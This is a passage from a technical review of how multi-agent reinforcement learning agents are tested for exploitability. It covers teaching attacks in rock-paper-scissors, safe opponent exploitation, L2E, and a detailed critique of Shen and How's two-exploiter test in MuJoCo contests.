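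Exploiters can also train as a group. Martin and Sandholm maintain several candidate best responses at once and use whichever currently does best. In some games, one candidate did better early on and the others never had a chance to improve. They fixed this by giving every candidate some weight based on its rank. With four candidates, the best gets four times the weight of the worst.

#### Starting points

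Researchers disagree about where an exploiter should start. Gleave and colleagues started from random weights and saw this as an advantage, because self-play can settle into a pair of policies that no small change improves, and an exploiter that starts far from that pair is more likely to find a different way to win. Timbers and colleagues blamed their failure in chess partly on a random start, and suggested first training the exploiter's network to predict the results of the agent's games against itself. Each kind of start can fail where the other succeeds, so it makes sense to divide the training runs between them.

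Whoever trains an exploiter also chooses where each game starts. Lanier and colleagues began some training games from positions recorded in earlier play, and their agents then learned even the 20-step games. The recorded players walked to the right squares but chose their cards at random, so the method didn't require recordings of good strategy. A sumo exploiter could start some training games in the middle of a recorded bout, already upright and close to its opponent.

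This method needs care because the agent might never reach some of the recorded positions. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to expose the problem, agents that trained only from recorded positions learned the wrong strategy. Agents did much better if they started half their games normally and received a signal indicating the type of start. An exploiter should also train with this mix and signal, but its score should come only from games with a normal start.

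#### Access to the agent

Exploiters can have very different amounts of information about the agent. Gleave and colleagues' exploiters could only play against it. Bui and colleagues built an approximate copy of the agent by watching it play. Timbers and colleagues used the agent's actual policy during search, for example to work out which cards it was likely to hold after a given bet.

More information during training can only help an exploiter find weaknesses, but a best response has to play the scored games with only the information that the rules allow. For this reason, Timbers and colleagues hid the agent's real cards from their exploiter. In RoboSumo, a player can't see its opponent's legs. An exploiter that saw them during scoring might win more than any legal opponent could, and the result would then no longer be a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

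#### Learning curves

A single exploitability figure also doesn't show how difficult the weakness was to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, but anyone can beat the second. Measuring how much training an exploiter needs to beat each player can distinguish them.

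In Ding's results, nearly all the exploiters ended up with win rates of 90% or more, so final win rates barely separate the agents. Comparing how much training the exploiters needed would help. If exploiters won half their games against one agent after 2 million training steps and against another after 50 million, the second agent would clearly be harder to exploit in practice.

The curve also helps to judge a failed search. If an exploiter has never won a game, it probably never had a reward to learn from, as in the chess experiment. If its win rate is still rising at the end, training stopped too early. A curve that levels off is more reassuring, but the exploiter may still be stuck with a mediocre strategy. Plotting every run, not just the best, shows whether success was typical or depended on one lucky seed.

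#### Computing cost

Gleave and colleagues trained an exploiter in about 8 hours on four processor cores. Board games can take far more computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day to train an exploiter in chess or Go. They see no reason to use a learned exploiter where exact calculation is possible, since in Leduc poker the learned exploiter took 5 million times as long as the exact calculation.

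A thorough search takes many times the compute of a single run. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each agent, while earlier studies typically trained between 30 and 200. Testing the six training methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or nearly 1,400 per method, excluding the hours spent choosing the agents' own settings. If each exploiter in a two-player contest takes 32 core-hours to train, the same 1,400 hours would be enough for only about 43 exploiters, and training 2,328 would take nearly 75,000 core-hours.

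Testing adaptation takes more compute because each adapted policy needs its own exploiters. With five target opponents and ten exploiters per policy, a tester would have to train 60 exploiters, including ten for the agent before it adapts. That takes about 1,900 core-hours, or a little over a day on a 64-core cluster.

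## Exploiting an agent while it is learning

An exploiter trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive agent tests only one policy, while the agent itself changes its policy based on the games it has just played. Its opponent therefore has some control over what it learns, and may be able to lead it into a policy it would never have reached against the target. Testing against a frozen copy can't reveal this weakness because the copy has stopped learning.

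### Three measures for an agent that learns

Suppose a match has $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the agent plays a policy $\pi^{(t)}$ that its learning rule computes from the earlier rounds, and the opponent plays $\sigma^{(t)}$. Exploitability before adaptation is the familiar measure, applied to the starting policy:

$$E_{\text{before}}=v^*-\min_\sigma u(\pi_0,\sigma)$$

Exploitability after adaptation applies it to the policy $\pi_1$ that the agent reaches by learning from the target opponent. Different games with the same target can lead to different policies, so the formula takes an average over those games:

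$$E_{\text{after}}=v^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\sigma u(\pi_1,\sigma)\Big]$$

The rule loss is how far the agent's average return over a whole match can fall below the value of the game when the opponent plans across rounds:

$$E_{\text{rule}}(T)=v^*-\min_\Phi\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\big(\pi^{(t)},\sigma^{(t)}\big)\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the opponent's plan, a procedure for choosing each $\sigma^{(t)}$ from everything that has happened so far. The rule loss is never negative, because the opponent could play an equilibrium policy in every round. It also can't exceed the exploitability of the weakest policy the learning rule can reach. But $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are only two of those policies, so the rule loss can be larger than both other measures.

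### The teaching attack

In a teaching attack, an opponent plays badly on purpose until the agent adjusts, then punishes the adjustment. A match of 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors shows how it works. The agent follows what can be called the locked rule:

- In rounds 1 to 20, it chooses at random.
- If the opponent has made the same throw every time, then in rounds 21 to 40 the agent plays the counter to that throw half the time and chooses at random otherwise.
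- If the opponent still hasn't changed its throw by the end of round 40, the agent plays the counter in all 60 remaining rounds.
- If the opponent changes its throw at any point in the first 40 rounds, the agent chooses at random for the rest of the match.

Against an opponent that always plays rock, the agent earns an average of 0 points in the first 20 rounds, 10 in the next 20 and 60 in the last 60, or 70 in total. An opponent that knows the rule can do this instead:

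| Rounds | Agent | Opponent | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Random | Rock | 0 |
| 21–40 | Paper half the time, otherwise random | Rock | −10 |
| 41–100 | Paper | Scissors | +60 |
| Whole match | | | +50 |

The opponent gives up 10 points to win 60. No other plan does better, because an opponent that changes its throw before round 41 gains at most half a point on average. The rule loss is therefore 50/100, or 0.5 points per round.

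Under a reversible rule, the agent behaves in the same way, except that it also returns to random play if the opponent changes its throw after round 40. The teaching attack then loses 10 points and wins back only 1. The opponent's best plan is to play rock for 20 rounds and scissors in round 21, which gains half a point over the whole match.

| Learning rule | Target opponent | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Rule loss |
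|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Always rock | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Locked | Random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversible | Always rock | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |

Against a random target, the locked rule almost never leaves random play, so both snapshots look perfectly safe even though the rule is easy to exploit. Against a target that always plays rock, the two rules reach the same policy with the same fit, but one loses a hundred times as much as the other to an opponent that plans ahead.

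The reversible rule also has a drawback. Suppose a target plays rock for 40 rounds, then plays it 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. Over the last 60 rounds, the locked rule averages 51 points. The reversible rule averages about 8.5, because it stops exploiting the target after the first throw that isn't rock.

Some learning rules limit the damage from any teaching attack. Let $R_T$ be a rule's regret, the amount by which its total return falls short of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. That policy earns at least the value of the game in each round, so

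$$E_{\text{rule}}(T)\le \frac{R_T}{T}$$

for any rule that keeps its expected regret below $R_T$ against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a standard rule called multiplicative weights, which gradually favours the throws that would have done best so far, keeps this limit below 0.15 over 100 rounds and below 0.015 over 10,000. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines regret minimisation with equilibrium play, and proves that an agent can exploit weak strategies in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk". No comparable guarantee covers the neural-network learners in MuJoCo, and the worst-case games of Liu and colleagues show that low regret can be out of reach even in small games with many steps.

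### Opponent shaping

Research on opponent shaping studies how one learner can steer another's updates. Suppose the agent has weights $\theta$, its opponent has weights $\phi$, and the agent takes one gradient step after playing:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta u(\theta,\phi)$$

An ordinary opponent adjusts $\phi$ to lower $u(\theta,\phi)$, as if the agent would stay the same. A shaping opponent lowers $u(\theta',\phi)$, the agent's return after its update. Because $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$, the gradient it follows has an additional term:

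$$\frac{d}{d\phi}u(\theta',\phi)=\frac{\partial u}{\partial\phi}+\left(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta'}$$

The additional term measures how a change in the opponent's play alters what the agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in 2018. The forum essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* applies the idea to both purposes, though only manipulation is useful in a zero-sum contest.

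Some teaching attacks require planning more than one update ahead. In the rock-paper-scissors match, the opponent has to plan further because it loses points for 20 rounds before it gains anything. FURTHER, which Kim, Riemer and colleagues tested in RoboSumo, takes long-run results into account, but we can't tell from its win rates whether it ever gave up points early to mislead its opponent. Kim, Liu and colleagues' method loses points early and gains them later, which fits the pattern of a teaching attack, but only in rock-paper-scissors.

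A direct test in RoboSumo would compare a shaping opponent with one that plays the same series of policies whatever the agent does. Since both opponents play the same policies, if the agent does worse against the shaping opponent, the cause is how that opponent responds to the agent. Shen and How train an exploiter while the agent adapts, but each of the exploiter's training steps treats the agent's current policy as fixed.

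### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In small games, an agent can protect itself by tracking its opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) developed several such algorithms in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. According to Jeary and Turrini, the paper disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's own earlier conjecture that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. An older method by McCracken and Bowling also used a changing risk limit, but its guarantee held only for infinitely long matches.

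The account starts at zero. If $b_t$ is what the opponent plays in round $t$, the balance changes as follows:

$$k_1=0,\qquad k_{t+1}=k_t+u\big(\pi^{(t)},b_t\big)-v^*$$

In each round, the agent may use any policy whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. One algorithm plays a best response to its model of the opponent whenever that response is within the limit, and an equilibrium policy otherwise. Another approach is to find the policy that does best against the model without exceeding the limit. *Safe Equilibrium* notes that the restricted Nash response solves this problem for some fixed limit.

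The balance can never fall below zero, because a policy can't lose more than its exploitability in a round. Adding up all the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u\big(\pi^{(t)},b_t\big)-v^*\Big]=k_{T+1}\ge 0$$

so the agent's expected return over the match is at least the value of the game, even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

The account stays empty until the opponent makes a mistake that lowers its expected payoff against an equilibrium policy, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw averages zero against random play, the equilibrium policy. An agent that follows their method would therefore play at random for all 100 rounds and average zero, even against an opponent that always plays rock.

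Suppose instead that the opponent can forfeit a round, in which case it loses a point whatever the agent throws. It forfeits round 1, plays rock in rounds 2 to 11 and then switches to scissors. The agent plays at random in round 1 and gains 1 point, which is enough to cover a loss if it plays paper in the next round. It plays paper for ten rounds, and its balance rises to 11. Even if it never notices the switch, it can lose only 11 rounds before the balance reaches zero and it has to return to random play. The teaching attack therefore wins back only the points the opponent lost earlier, and the agent ends with an average of 0, the value of the game.

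Other methods limit the exploitability of each policy instead of the total loss over a match. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes "adaptation safety", which requires the adapted strategy to be no more exploitable than the strategy the agent would otherwise have used ($E_{\text{after}} \le E_{\text{before}}$).

In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), the agent starts from a policy with a known worst-case return, $v_{\text{ref}}$. Every policy it uses afterwards, including those used only to gather information, must guarantee at least $v_{\text{ref}}-\rho$, where $\rho$ is a chosen safety budget. This limits the rule loss to $v^*-v_{\text{ref}}+\rho$ a round, because no opponent can lead the agent to a policy with a lower guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors with a budget of 0.1, the agent could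 play paper 10% of the time and choose at random otherwise. It would earn 0.1 a round from an opponent that always plays rock and lose at most 0.1 a round to a teaching attack.

### Why these guarantees don't transfer to MuJoCo

Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee applies to repeated, finite, two-player zero-sum games. The agent must know the value of the game, have at least one exact equilibrium policy, and be able to compute the exploitability of any policy it considers. It must also work out what the opponent's play was worth. In poker, the agent sees only what the opponent did with the cards it was dealt, so the version Jeary and Turrini describe assumes the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that didn't arise.

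In MuJoCo, the value of an asymmetric contest is usually unknown, and even in a symmetric contest, no available policy is known to guarantee the value. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts relative to the starting policy's worst-case return. This removes the need for an equilibrium, but it still requires the exact worst-case return.

An exploiter can't supply that figure because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and safety requires an upper bound. Suppose the balance is 0.3 and the strongest exploiter wins 0.2 per game against a policy the agent is considering. The policy appears safe, but if its true exploitability is 0.8, the agent could lose more than twice its balance in a single round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* avoids this problem by computing an exact best response to each policy before the agent uses it, but this works only in games small enough to solve. Shen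 and How likewise say it is unclear how to extend safe-exploitation methods that need the whole game tree to contests with continuous dynamics.

Mistakes are also hard to measure. A wrestler that falls over may have a bad policy or may have been unlucky, and one game isn't enough to tell which. The longest match in the main RoboSumo experiment was 300 games. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the average score over 300 evenly matched games has a standard error of about 0.06, so a mistake that lowers the average by 0.05 would be too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging also assumes that the opponent plays the same way throughout, but an opponent using a teaching attack deliberately changes how it plays.

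The agent also cannot treat its actual winnings as gifts. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors at random in round 1 and, if it wins, risks the point by playing paper in round 2. The agent wins round 1 in a third of matches, and an opponent that plays scissors in round 2 then beats it. The agent therefore loses an average of a third of a point over the two rounds, although the value of the game is zero.

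### L2E and opponents that stay hard to exploit

Even without a guarantee, an agent can train against opponents that expose weaknesses in how it adapts. *L2E* ("learning to exploit"; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a base policy that adapts to a new opponent in a few gradient steps, much as in MAML. It generates the training opponents in two stages rather than using hand-picked ones.

The first stage looks for an opponent that the agent can't exploit even after adapting to it. It starts with a randomly initialised opponent and repeats four steps:

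1. The base policy plays a small number of games against the opponent.
2. The base policy takes one gradient step, which produces an adapted copy.
3. The adapted copy plays the opponent.
4. The opponent updates its weights to lower the adapted copy's reward.

The second stage produces new opponents, rewarding each one for playing differently from those already found. The base policy then trains against a sample of all the opponents, with the aim of doing well after it adapts.

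This resembles opponent shaping, but the opponent's update treats the adapted copy as a fixed part of the environment, so it ignores how the opponent's play affects what the agent learns. The opponent uses the same policy in the games the agent learns from and in the games that follow, so it never teaches the agent a habit and then switches policies to exploit it. An opponent may also be hard to exploit simply because it plays well, not because it has found a weakness in the agent's learning.

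Wu, Li and colleagues tested the method in Leduc poker, a larger version called BigLeduc, a soccer game on a 6-by-9 grid, and rock-paper-scissors. None of these involves continuous control. The table gives the average returns in Leduc poker after three gradient steps. The MAML agent trained against hand-written or randomly generated opponents, and the agent in the last column built an explicit model of its opponent.

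| Opponent | L2E | MAML | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.42 ± 0.32 | 1.27 ± 0.17 | 0.30 ± 0.15 |
| Always calls | 1.34 ± 0.14 | −0.23 ± 0.22 | −0.01 ± 0.05 |
| Plays by strength of hand | 0.38 ± 0.17 | −1.42 ± 0.07 | −0.13 ± 0.20 |
| Plays near equilibrium | −0.03 ± 0.14 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −0.36 ± 0.11 |
| Sees the agent's cards | −1.15 ± 0.27 | −2.93 ± 0.17 | −1.82 ± 0.28 |

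L2E did best against every opponent except the random one, from which MAML won three times as much. In BigLeduc, L2E had the highest average against each of the four opponents, although its lead over MAML against the random player was well within the margin of error. In grid soccer, it adapted to both an aggressive and a defensive opponent, and it did worse when the researchers removed either stage of opponent generation.

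The matches against the near-equilibrium opponent are the closest these results come to a safety test. L2E roughly broke even, so adapting didn't lead the agent into mistakes that lose to sound play. But an equilibrium player doesn't look for an opponent's weaknesses, and the tests included no opponent trained to beat the agent after it had adapted.

The rock-paper-scissors experiment suggests how an opponent could exploit an agent while it is learning. The base policy settled close to uniform play, but after three gradient steps against an opponent that always played rock, it played paper almost every time. Its exploitability rose from near 0 to about 1. A policy that started at exactly uniform play learned the same response much more slowly. Training for fast adaptation helped the agent respond better to its opponent after three steps, but it also let an opponent lead the agent into an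 exploitable policy sooner.

### Choices in testing a learning rule

A test of the whole learning rule must specify what the exploiter knows about the agent's updates. The exploiter might see only the games, receive the agent's weights after each round, or have a copy of the learning rule to practise on. More access makes a teaching attack easier to find, but the extra access must end when scoring begins, as with any exploiter.

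An exploiter that doesn't know the rule has to find the attack by trial and error, which is slow because each trial is a whole match. A RoboSumo match of 300 episodes can last 150,000 steps, so the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues gave each exploiter would cover only about 133 full-length matches. A faster search would start by training an exploiter against the policy the agent reaches after adapting to the target. The tester could then have an opponent play like the target at first and switch to the exploiter's policy, trying a different round for the switch in each match. A match of 100 rounds has only 99 places to switch. Against the locked rule, this search would find the best possible attack, a switch from rock to scissors after round 40. In general, it gives only a lower bound on the rule loss.

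The agent's memory must carry over from round to round, unlike in a snapshot test, and the tester resets it only between matches. Resetting an agent that learns by gradient steps means restoring its initial weights and clearing any stored games, such as the 75 episodes that the RoboSumo meta-learners kept. Otherwise the agent starts a match with what it learned from an earlier opponent.

The tester also has to decide whether an opponent may switch policies during a match. If it can't, no teaching attack is possible, and the locked rule appears safe because an opponent that plays the same way in every round wins almost nothing against it. If it can, the score should include the rounds in which the opponent was teaching. If the contest treats the first 40 rounds as unscored practice, teaching doesn't lower the opponent's score, and the locked rule's loss rises from 0.5 to 1 per scored round.

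The length of the match matters for the same reason. If the locked rule always commits after round 40, it loses 0.95 points a round in a match of 1,000 rounds, because the opponent has 960 rounds to recover the 10 points it lost while teaching. In a match of 50 rounds, the attack only breaks even, and the opponent does better by switching in round 21, which gains it half a point on average.

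## The two-exploiter test of Shen and How

Few experiments in physical contests have measured both how well an agent adapts to its opponent and how exploitable it is. Shen and How did this in 2022, while the agent was still adapting. They trained one exploiter as the target opponent and a second to look for weaknesses that appeared as the agent adapted to the target.

### The protocol

The experiments used the forward-against-backward contest with two shared bodies, a chain-like Swimmer and a four-legged Ant. The agent always had the forward role. Each episode lasted 500 steps, and both players could see the positions and velocities of the whole body.

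The preparation had three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of five policies for each side. In each of 10,000 episodes, a randomly chosen policy from one side plays a randomly chosen policy from the other, and both update.
2. Between these updates, train an exploiter against the agent's five policies, which don't learn from those games.
3. Freeze both ensembles and train the exploiter for another 5,000 episodes in Swimmer or 2,000 in Ant.

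Training the exploiter alongside the ensembles stops the agent from becoming too strong for the exploiter to learn anything. The extra episodes in step 3 ensure that the exploiter has found a weakness, so the agent can gain by adapting.

The adaptation phase then has three more steps:

4. Freeze the exploiter, which is now the target, and record 10 episodes (5,000 steps) of it playing the agent.
5. Create a second exploiter with the same weights as the target.
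6. Alternate between updating the agent, using the recordings, and updating the second exploiter against the agent's current policies.

The target's reward measures fit. Since the target no longer learns, a fall in its reward means the agent is playing better against it. The second exploiter's reward measures safety, because it rises if the agent becomes easier to beat.

The agent trains for a long time on short recordings of the target. Shen and How score the runs up to 20 million steps in Swimmer (4,000 times the length of the recordings) and 35 million in Ant (7,000 times).

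### The method they tested

The agent spends those steps training against a model of the target. Shen and How derive the model from Bayes' rule. Before seeing any games, the agent should expect an equilibrium opponent, because preparing for one leaves it least exploitable. The recordings $\mathcal D$ then shift that expectation:

$$p(\sigma\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p_{\text{eq}}(\sigma)\,p(\mathcal D\mid\sigma)$$

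Nobody can compute this for a simulated robot, so they make two approximations. The opponent ensemble $\mathcal E$ from the preparation replaces the equilibrium, and a single most probable policy replaces the whole distribution. With one further term, the model $\hat\sigma$ is the policy that minimises

$$d(\mathcal E,\sigma)\;-\;\lambda_1\!\!\sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal D}\!\!\log\sigma(a\mid o)\;+\;\lambda_2\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

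where $o$ is what the target observed and $a$ is what it did. (The paper prints the middle term without its minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising that version would make the recorded actions less likely.)

The ensemble term $d$ keeps the model's play close to that of the five opponent policies. Shen and How saw no clear reason to prefer any standard measure of distance between policies, so they train a network to distinguish the model's play from the ensemble's and reward the model when the network can't tell them apart. The middle term simply trains the model to imitate the recorded actions.

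The last term rewards the model for beating the agent. It has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, and Shen and How added it because it helped in experiments. They say it helps because the model finds the agent's weaknesses, and the agent learns to correct them by training against the model.

### How the scores work

Shen and How compare each agent with two references. An oracle trains directly against the target, and an ensemble-trained agent continues to train against the five opponent policies without using the recordings. Let $A_1$ be the area under the target's reward curve and $A_2$ the area under the second exploiter's. The scores are

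$$\text{fit score}=\frac{A_1^{\text{ens}}-A_1}{A_1^{\text{ens}}-A_1^{\text{oracle}}},\qquad \text{safety score}=\frac{A_2^{\text{oracle}}-A_2}{A_2^{\text{oracle}}-A_2^{\text{ens}}}$$

The oracle therefore scores 1 for fit and 0 for safety, while the ensemble-trained agent scores 0 for fit and 1 for safety. The fit score excludes most of the gain from practice alone, because the ensemble-trained agent gets as much extra practice as the others.

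Suppose the target averages 100 points against the ensemble-trained agent and 40 against the oracle. An agent that holds the target to 70 has a fit score of 0.5. Suppose also that the second exploiter averages 110 against the ensemble-trained agent and 160 against the oracle. An agent that holds that exploiter to 110 has a safety score of 1, and an agent that concedes 206 scores −0.92.

Shen and How also report a gap score based on the difference $A_2-A_1$. The score is 1 for the oracle and 0 for the ensemble-trained agent. They interpret a low score as a sign that the agent is hard to exploit.

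Results for Swimmer:

| Agent | Fit | Safety | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble-trained | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 0.27 |
| Without the ensemble term | 0.67 | −0.92 | −0.25 | 1.23 |
| Without imitation | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Without the reward for winning | 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 0.25 |

Results for Ant:

| Agent | Fit | Safety | Sum | Gap |
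|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble-trained | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Full method | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Without the ensemble term | 0.76 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 1.07 |
| Without imitation | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Without the reward for winning | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

### Do the tables support the conclusions?

The best-supported conclusion is that the ensemble term makes adaptation safer. Removing it lowered safety by 1.93 in Swimmer and 1.39 in Ant, by far the largest differences in the tables, while raising fit by only 0.17 and 0.16.

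Without that term, the agent was even less safe than the oracle. One possible reason is that plain imitation has the same weakness here as in the maze race. The agent may have learned to win in ways that would fail against a competent opponent, such as the one the oracle trains against.

Shen and How also conclude that the full method has the best overall score. This is true in Ant but not in Swimmer, where the version without the reward for winning scored 1.59 and the full method scored 1.51. The difference may be noise, but either way only the Ant results support including that reward, which raised safety there from 0.25 to 0.79.

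In Ant, the second exploiter needed a lot of training before it could exploit the agent whose model had no reward for winning. A shorter test would have made that agent look safer. The other agents' safety scores might also have fallen if the second exploiter had trained longer.

Shen and How say that every agent that used imitation in Swimmer had a fit comparable to the oracle's, but in the table these agents are only half to two thirds of the way from the ensemble-trained agent to the oracle. They may have come closer by the end of training, since an area averages over a long period, but the tables don't give final rewards.

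Shen and How draw another doubtful conclusion from the gap score. They say that the agent without imitation is slightly less exploitable than the two agents that use both imitation and the ensemble term, and that this difference is an inevitable drawback of exploiting the target. In Swimmer, the agent without imitation has the smallest gap of the three, at 0.05, but also the lowest safety score, at 0.69 against 1.01 and 1.07.

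On the invented points scale, the target would average about 110 against the agent without imitation, and the second exploiter about 126. Against the full method, the target would average 70 and the second exploiter about 110. The agent without imitation has the smaller gap because it does badly against both exploiters, even though the second exploiter scores more against it than against the full method.

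The gap score adds little to the other two, because it is a weighted average of them:

$$\text{gap}=w\,(1-\text{safety})+(1-w)\,\text{fit}$$

The weight $w$ depends on how far apart the two references are on each measure. In Swimmer, a weight of 0.45 reproduces all four published gaps, but no single weight does this in Ant. There, the version without the ensemble term and the version without the reward for winning both imply a weight of about 0.37, which would give the full method a gap of 0.46 instead of the published 0.37. Either Shen and How calculated the Ant gaps over a different period or one of the figures is wrong.

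They also report that fit and safety tend to move in opposite directions. This is true by definition for the two references, and the agents without the ensemble term gained some fit but lost a lot of safety. In Swimmer, however, the full method scored better on both than the version without imitation.

### Weaknesses in the design

Repeating the test more carefully would not fix all of its problems. One is that the target is an exploiter, an opponent trained to beat the agent. The agent therefore starts out losing, and adapting consists largely of fixing a weakness, which can also make it safer against other opponents. The test never covers the riskier case, in which an agent that already plays well meets a clumsy opponent.

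Adding ordinary targets of different strengths and styles would fix this problem. Repeating the preparation with a new random seed would produce a new opponent ensemble containing five such targets. Earlier versions of those five policies could serve as weaker targets.

Another problem is that the second exploiter begins as a copy of the target, so an agent that has learned to counter the target has also learned to counter the exploiter's initial style. The safety score can therefore partly reflect fit to the target, which may be why imitation improved both scores in Swimmer. The test could also miss a weakness that only a completely different style of play would exploit.

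The second exploiter also trains against an agent that keeps changing. By the time the exploiter has learned to exploit one weakness, the agent may have replaced that weakness with another. The agent could therefore score well even if a fully trained exploiter could beat each of its snapshots. Training against a frozen agent, as in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), avoids this problem.

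A better test would take snapshots at several points during adaptation and train new exploiters against each, starting some from random weights, some from the target and some from the opponent ensemble. The original second exploiter is still a useful extra check because it can find a weakness that appears only briefly between two snapshots.

The design can't detect teaching attacks either. The agent learns about the target only from ten episodes, which the tester records before the second exploiter exists. No opponent can deliberately mislead the agent, so the test measures how exploitable the policies the agent reaches are, not the weaknesses of its learning rule.

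A tester could test the learning rule with an opponent that plays the ten recorded episodes in a misleading style and then switches to exploiting the adapted agent. Each attempt would require a full adaptation run of at least 20 million steps. The tester could start with a few simple deceptions, such as having one member of the opponent ensemble play the recorded games.

### Weaknesses in this run of the test

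Other problems come from the test's execution, and a new run with the same design could fix them. Shen and How don't state how many times they repeated the training, and their tables have no margins of error. A difference as small as 0.08 between two sums is therefore impossible to interpret.

Each repeat should start from step 1 rather than from the adaptation phase, because a new random seed in the preparation produces a different agent, target and second exploiter. The published results should also include the raw rewards, because the scores don't show how far apart the two references were.

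Shen and How chose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by hand after looking at the rewards of both exploiters. They considered four values for each weight, which gave 16 combinations. The target was new to the agent when adaptation began, but neither exploiter counts as a held-out opponent, because both influenced the choice of weights.

Keeping the best of 16 combinations inflates the result, just as keeping the best of several exploiters does. If all 16 were equally good but their sums varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best would still score about 0.35 above the average. Shen and How don't say whether they tuned the reduced versions separately. If they reused the full method's weights, the comparison favoured the full method. However, selection is unlikely to explain the effect of the ensemble term, because removing the term lowered the sum by 1.76 in Swimmer and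 1.23 in Ant.

In a new run, the researchers should tune every version equally with one set of exploiters and then score each version with another. Wu and colleagues similarly guarded against selection in their MuJoCo experiment by keeping as targets all the blockers they trained.

The scoring also leaves out the first 10 million steps of adaptation, which is half of the Swimmer period and more than a quarter of the Ant period. Yet Shen and How's definition of safety covers the whole adaptation phase. If an agent was easy to beat early on but recovered later, its early losses would not lower its score.

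The omitted period includes the start of adaptation, when the two exploiters are identical and their shared reward estimates the agent's worst case before it adapts. Subtracting that reward from the second exploiter's final reward would give a rough estimate of how much exploitability had changed, although the second exploiter has trained for much longer by the end.

The ensembles may be poor substitutes for an equilibrium. Ten thousand episodes amount to 5 million steps, and each policy takes part in about a fifth of them, so it learns from only about a million. More elaborate methods can also produce exploitable policies. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) reports that several existing methods, including PSRO, did so in two-player Atari games.

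A safety score of 1 therefore means only that an agent is about as safe as one trained against the ensemble. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* offers a reason to use a relative standard like this. It argues that the usual definition of safety is too strict because an agent's strategy may be exploitable even before it tries to exploit anyone. But readers still need to know how exploitable the ensemble-trained agent is. Anyone repeating the test should train the ensembles for longer and report how much the strongest exploiter wins from that agent.

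In both contests, each player controls part of the same body, so the results may not apply to robots that have to knock each other over or get past each other. The protocol doesn't require a shared body, so researchers could run it in RoboSumo or You Shall Not Pass. They could also swap the players' roles in Swimmer and Ant.

The comparison also omits a simple alternative to the ensemble term, in which the agent plays some of its training games against a plain imitation of the target and the rest against the opponent ensemble. This resembles the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the estimated model with probability $p$ and an equilibrium policy otherwise. If this mixture did equally well, combining imitation and the ensemble in a single opponent model would be unnecessary.

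### Later work

The test appears to have no published replication. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Scenarios* (2022), includes the adaptation method alongside other work on ensembles, including implicit ensemble training, which aims to make agents more robust than earlier ensembles did, with much less computation and memory. Shen and How (2023) published that method separately in *Implicit Ensemble Training for Efficient and Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Ensembles that need less computation would make it easier to repeat the preparation with many seeds.

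*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) studies an agent that plays many hands of poker against opponents who may change their style. An adjustment that looks safe in one hand can add up to a large risk over a session, and the agent may keep relying on old information after its opponent has changed. The method therefore limits the agent's total departure from a reference policy, and the experiments include four kinds of opponent change. Shen and How's target never changes, so their test can't show how long an agent would keep relying on ten outdated episodes.

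The closest later work in MuJoCo is the constrained self-play of Wu and colleagues, who don't cite Shen and How. Their opponent model also imitates recorded games and tries to beat the agent, but it has no ensemble term. It is therefore trained on the same form of objective as the version that scored worst on safety in Shen and How's tables.

The two methods also differ in other ways that could affect safety. Wu and colleagues train the agent and the model together from the start, while Shen and How begin with a trained agent and a random model. The weight on imitation may also differ. Researchers could test Shen and How's main finding in a contest between two separate bodies by training several exploiters against the runner that Wu and colleagues adapted, with and without an added ensemble term.

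## Reporting the two scores together

A test like Shen and How's gives every agent two scores, and the agent that fits its target best may also be the easiest to exploit. Anyone choosing between agents then has to weigh one score against the other. Researchers can add the scores, subtract a weighted exploitability from the fit, look for the best fit below a limit on exploitability, or plot both scores and leave the choice to the reader. Which agent wins can depend on the method used, even when the results are the same.

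### Four rankings of three invented agents

The figures in this example are invented. Three agents start from the same trained policy and play a symmetric contest without draws. One stays fixed, one adapts freely to the target opponent, and one adapts under a constraint, such as a penalty for moving too far from its original policy.

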